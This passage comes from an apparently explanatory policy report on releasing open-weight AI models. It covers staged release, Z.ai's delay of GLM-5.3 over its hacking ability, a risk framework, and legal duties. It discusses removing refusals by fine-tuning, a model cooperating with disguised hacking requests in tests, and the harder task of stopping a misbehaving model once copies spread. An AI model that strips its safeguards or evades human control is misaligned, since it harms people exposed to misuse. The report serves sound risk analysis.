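But giving both sides the same model doesn't necessarily help them equally. Thinking Machines notes that a model could help defenders patch flaws first or help attackers exploit many unpatched systems. An attacker needs only one working route into a network, while the network's owner has to find the flaw, test the fix and install it everywhere. The owner also has advantages, such as access to the source code and permission to test the system openly. Which side gains more can depend on the software, the speed of updates and the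 type of attack, so evidence from one incident response doesn't settle the question for hacking, let alone biology.

#### Displacement to other countries' models

Three government policies are easy to confuse: forbidding domestic companies to use certain open-weight models, forbidding domestic developers to publish them, and letting each developer decide whether to publish.

A ban on using the models has the weakest safety case. Amodei notes that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. It would mostly protect American companies from competition.

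Displacement is a serious objection to limits on publication whenever another country offers an equivalent model. Gomes expects restrictions to push demand towards unmonitored tools, foreign providers and smuggled hardware. As evidence that people evade restrictions, he cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors between October 2024 and May 2025 before US authorities broke it up.

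Amodei, by contrast, argues that chip smuggling is a reason for governments to enforce export controls more strictly. Controls can be useful even when they leak, because the amount that gets through matters. Withholding a model can also have some benefit even if people use another one instead, as long as the best alternative is several months behind.

The problem becomes smaller if countries act together. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international concern because the risks cross borders. Its more than 100 contributors, including staff of Chinese and American developers, agreed on research priorities but not on which models to withhold. Amodei thinks limited cooperation with China on biological weapons may be possible because preventing them is in China's interest too.

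### Positions and interests

The table shows what the main participants propose and what would most weaken each position.

| Participant | Proposal | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | No ban; mandatory tests for capable models, open or closed | Tests that can't predict harm, or that some countries ignore |
| Microsoft and the other signatories | No premature restrictions; protections based on demonstrated harm | A first serious harm that arrives too late to contain |
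| UK AISI | Combine filtered training data, audits and staged release; avoid releasing high-risk weights | Safeguards that fail and audits that miss dangers |
| Casper and colleagues | Worst-case tests, better data filtering and tracing, and preparation for failures | Continued lack of durable safeguards |
| Seger and colleagues | Staged or gated access for the most capable models | Leaks, or equivalent models released elsewhere |
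| Gomes | Wide access, with safeguards built into computing hardware | Hardware controls that don't work on existing machines |

Casper was also a lead writer of the Singapore Consensus, which gives the same priorities for open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues say that once a model's weights are public, societies can't rely on prevention alone and must also get better at withstanding misuse.

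Every side has money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models would benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, is among those who say such scrutiny could become regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Anthropic, one of the companies with closed models, reached a valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

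The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells processors to people who run models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and hosting companies such as Fireworks earn money by serving models that others paid to train. OpenAI's position is harder to classify. Axios described OpenAI as Anthropic's ally against open models on 22 July, and OpenAI signed the letter two days later. Less than a month later, Brockman gave his warning about models with strong hacking skills. These positions are compatible if OpenAI supports open weights only for models below some level of danger, which would also fit its release of gpt-oss.

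Mishcon de Reya accuses AI companies of inconsistency because some that have been sued for training on allegedly pirated books object when others train on their models' outputs. The firm also argues that Anthropic, which sells models to US government and defence customers, is arguing about which state should have powerful AI, not about safety. That fairly describes Amodei's concern about China's government, but he lists misuse as a separate concern, which applies to models from any country. A company's interests are a good reason to check its evidence, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

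Mandatory tests could favour large companies if every developer had to pay for them. Amodei supports exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Whether the charge of regulatory capture was fair would then depend mostly on how capable a model must be to require testing and on who runs the tests.

### Policies between full release and none

*Beyond the Binary* argues against treating openness as a goal in itself and proposes tiers of release. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, similarly suggests stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights eventually available only to verified users for approved purposes.

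Toh and Jain propose assigning each model to one of three tiers based on its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of errors in its field, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating on any of these would decide the tier. A model sold for teaching would therefore go into the top tier if it could carry out dangerous attacks. They want independent public bodies to set the tiers, because developers would otherwise judge their own products.

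Thinking Machines proposes widening access as evidence accumulates:

| Stage | Purpose | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted use by trusted defenders | Find and fix weaknesses early | Monitor use and end access |
| Hosted fine-tuning by vetted defenders | Build tools that detect or block attacks | Monitor training and end access |
| White-box access for vetted researchers | Study how the model and its safeguards fail | End access, unless researchers have a copy |
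| Monitored access for the public | Observe misuse before controls disappear | Filter requests and ban accounts |
| Open weights | Let anyone run and modify the model | Publish advice and better versions |

The stages don't have to end with open weights, and each is supposed to depend on what the developer learned in the one before. The proposal also serves the business interests of Thinking Machines, which sells a hosted fine-tuning service, Tinker. The company says Tinker offers most of the benefits of openness with less risk than publishing the weights. That may be true for a start-up that wants a specialised model, but not for a user who needs to keep data local or avoid dependence on an American provider.

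Letting only approved users download a model is riskier than giving them hosted access. If 1,000 organisations each have a copy, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. A leak can therefore be likely even when vetting works well for each recipient. When one leaked copy would be dangerous, it is safer to let researchers work on the developer's machines.

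Developers could also remove dangerous capabilities before release. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training, which tries to confine selected abilities to parts of a model that the developer can leave out. Tse and colleagues say that researchers have so far demonstrated this separation only at small scale. If it worked on large models, a developer could publish most of a model and keep the dangerous part private.

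Thinking Machines applied some of these ideas to its own release. Before publishing the Inkling models, it had four outside organisations test Inkling and fine-tuned both models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that already posed by existing open-weight models. The fine-tuning tested what the models could do when they did not refuse, but apparently not what new capabilities an attacker could train into them. The company also leaves important questions open, including what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage and what should stop it.

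### The delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing GLM-5.3's weights for about two weeks while it ran safety tests and strengthened safeguards. The model card, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as training increased. Z.ai measured the model's score on ExploitBench at 54.4%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 78.0% for Mythos 5.

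Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously given safety as a public reason to delay open weights. Wagner is not disinterested, since Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai. Still, Z.ai set a useful precedent by treating publishing the weights as a separate decision from launching the model.

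The company took or promised several measures, which differ in how much they could achieve once the weights were public:

| Measure | Possible benefit during the delay | Possible benefit afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by selected security partners | Z.ai could discover a reason to postpone release | Others could use the findings, if published |
| Training to reject malicious tasks | Fewer people could misuse the model by prompting | The same, until someone modified the weights |
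| Filters and monitoring | Z.ai could block or detect misuse | None on private copies |
| "Trusted access" to the most sensitive hacking functions | Only verified users could reach them through Z.ai | None on private copies that can do the same work |
| Free scans of open-source software | Developers could fix flaws first | The fixes would still protect anyone who installed them |

Axios reports that Z.ai admitted it would be unable to control how people used or modified the public weights. By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for access to their models with the strongest hacking abilities and haven't set a date for lifting that requirement.

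During the delay, people could still use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's API or through subscriptions that started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. An attacker could try it this way too, but Z.ai could filter and monitor the requests, so the delay mainly postponed private, unfiltered use.

#### What two weeks could achieve

Two weeks is enough for a preliminary outside test. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on Kimi K3 seven days after its launch, though they ran only a few tests. CAISI took 22 days after the weights were published to complete its broader assessment of GLM-5.2. Its assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared on 17 September, almost three weeks after the planned release date. Z.ai's partners may have worked faster because they had earlier access, but a full independent assessment would probably have needed more than two weeks.

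It is also too short to fix most of the flaws such a model can find. Z.ai says its models found more than 2,400 vulnerabilities, some in the Linux kernel, a central part of many computers' operating systems. The news site baeke.info (2026) gives a total of 2,436, of which Z.ai had disclosed 53 and kept 2,383 under embargo. An embargoed flaw may already have an update, because developers often prepare one before anyone announces the problem, but someone still has to install it on each system. If defenders fixed half of the vulnerable systems every eight weeks, as in the earlier example, 84% would remain vulnerable after two weeks.

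The delay could have mattered more if the tests had been able to stop the release. Z.ai announced the tests and the approximate release date together. The model card contains no safety test results, so outsiders can't tell what the partners found, what Z.ai changed or what result would have led it to keep the weights private. In Anthropic's later tests, the public model usually cooperated with supposed security exercises, which suggests that the new refusal training had limited effect.

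The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 later showed 410,074 downloads in a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones, so a second delay would have been useless by then.

### The Z.ai and Concordia AI framework

In November 2026 Z.ai and Concordia AI published their framework for open-weight models. They adapted it from an earlier framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory that was written on the assumption that developers would keep control over access. In the new framework, they say that a capability acceptable in a closed model may be too dangerous in an open-weight one.

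Tse and colleagues reach this conclusion by considering four things together:

- **Deployment environment:** where people run the model, and who can oversee them.
- **Threat source:** who might cause harm, from ordinary users to groups with a developer's resources.
- **Enabling capability:** what a well-resourced attacker could get from the model after fine-tuning.
- **Societal resilience:** how well people and institutions could prevent or recover from the harm.

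Publishing the weights makes the environment less controlled and gives more people the chance to misuse the model, so the developer should stop at a lower level of capability. If the limit for a closed model were 60 on some scale of dangerous ability, the limit for an open-weight model might be 45. The framework contains no such numbers, and under it developers should make an overall judgement. Better defences could raise the limit, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable later.

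The judgement places a model in one of three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even after modification | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring for harm |
| Yellow | Risk is tolerable only with further protections | Release in stages, restrict access or offer only an API while evaluating the weights |
| Red | The model crosses a limit for unacceptable harm | Suspend or postpone release |

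This standard is demanding if developers apply it as written. The green zone covers versions with their refusals removed, so a developer can't justify full release by showing that the original model reliably refuses harmful requests. Tse and colleagues recognise that small increases in risk accumulate over successive releases, and recommend periodic reviews.

One of their proposals could work against that aim. It would give the most intensive checks to models that exceed the closed frontier, standard checks to models level with it, and lighter checks to models well below it. If an open-weight model could build a dangerous exploit and closed models then improved greatly, the open-weight model would fall well below the frontier and get lighter checks, even though a criminal could do just as much with it as before. To avoid this, developers would have to apply the red limits independently of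 the frontier.

The framework also sets aside loss-of-control risks, where an AI system acts beyond human control, on the grounds that there is no substantial evidence that open weights make them worse. That is a reasonable account of the evidence, but a misbehaving model might still be harder to stop when thousands of people have copies and nobody can switch them all off.

Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release but do not say which zone it belonged to. Their framework assigns staged release to the yellow zone and treats unrestricted weights, which followed for GLM-5.3, as appropriate only in the green zone. To follow the framework consistently, Z.ai would have needed evidence that even modified versions of the model posed an acceptable risk. The framework would be more convincing if Z.ai published such evidence for its next model and let an outside group check the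 classification.

### Release after independent tests

A scheduled release could depend on test results instead of just allowing time for tests. Several of the proposals above could fit together as follows:

1. The developer announces the earliest possible release date and gives independent testers the weights.
2. Before testing begins, the developer and the testers publish the results that would prevent release.
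3. The testers examine the original model and versions they have modified as an attacker might.
4. If the results are acceptable, the developer publishes the weights on schedule. Otherwise it retrains the model, limits access or waits for better defences.
5. The testers publish their findings, leaving out details that would help an attacker.

AISI considers full-access audits and training-data filtering the two most important techniques for managing open-weight risks. A fixed rule for acting on an audit would also address some of the criticism of OpenAI's gpt-oss tests, since METR could not see the thresholds behind the company's decision.

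Choosing the rule is difficult because no test can guarantee safety. An overly strict limit could keep useful models from researchers and defenders for years, and a developer in a country without the rule could publish an equivalent anyway. Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would have to be global to work. A voluntary version could still improve on Z.ai's delay, because the public would know in advance what evidence could change the developer's decision.

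### Current legal duties

The European Union's AI Act covers open-weight models as well as closed ones. Gomes writes that the Act presumes a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 calculations to train it. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of openly licensed models in this category must evaluate them, test them against attacks, track and report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. These duties don't prohibit publishing the weights.

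Computing power is an imperfect measure of danger. DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, uses about 37 billion parameters for each token. The usual estimate of six calculations per active parameter per training token gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

This is about a third of the threshold, although R1 roughly matched o1 on several tests. The European Commission can also include a model that falls below the threshold in the category, so the calculation doesn't settle its legal status.

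Someone who modifies a model can legally become its provider if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Gomes argues that removing safeguards takes too little computing power to reach the threshold for a significant modification. The rule may therefore apply to a company that retrains a model extensively but not to someone who makes a small, dangerous change, and an anonymous attacker would be unlikely to comply even if it did apply.

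A 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10^26 calculations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Amodei was still calling for mandatory testing in July 2026, though he said the administration had moved in that direction. In August, Axios reported that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models.

Reports that US testing exempts Chinese open-weight models remain unconfirmed. CAISI has tested several models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so the reports are wrong if they mean that the US government doesn't test such models. But a government can test a model without requiring its developer to wait for the results before releasing it, as happened with GLM-5.2.

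China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has published an AI safety framework that covers open models. Tse and colleagues report that it calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about risks and security responsibilities, and specify prohibited uses. These are recommendations, and they depend heavily on cooperation after release.

Legal responsibility for a harmful modified copy of a model is still unsettled, according to Tse and colleagues. Gomes notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive can make businesses liable for modified models that they deploy. This liability gives a hospital or software company a reason to retest a model after fine-tuning it, but has little effect on a criminal whom investigators can't identify.
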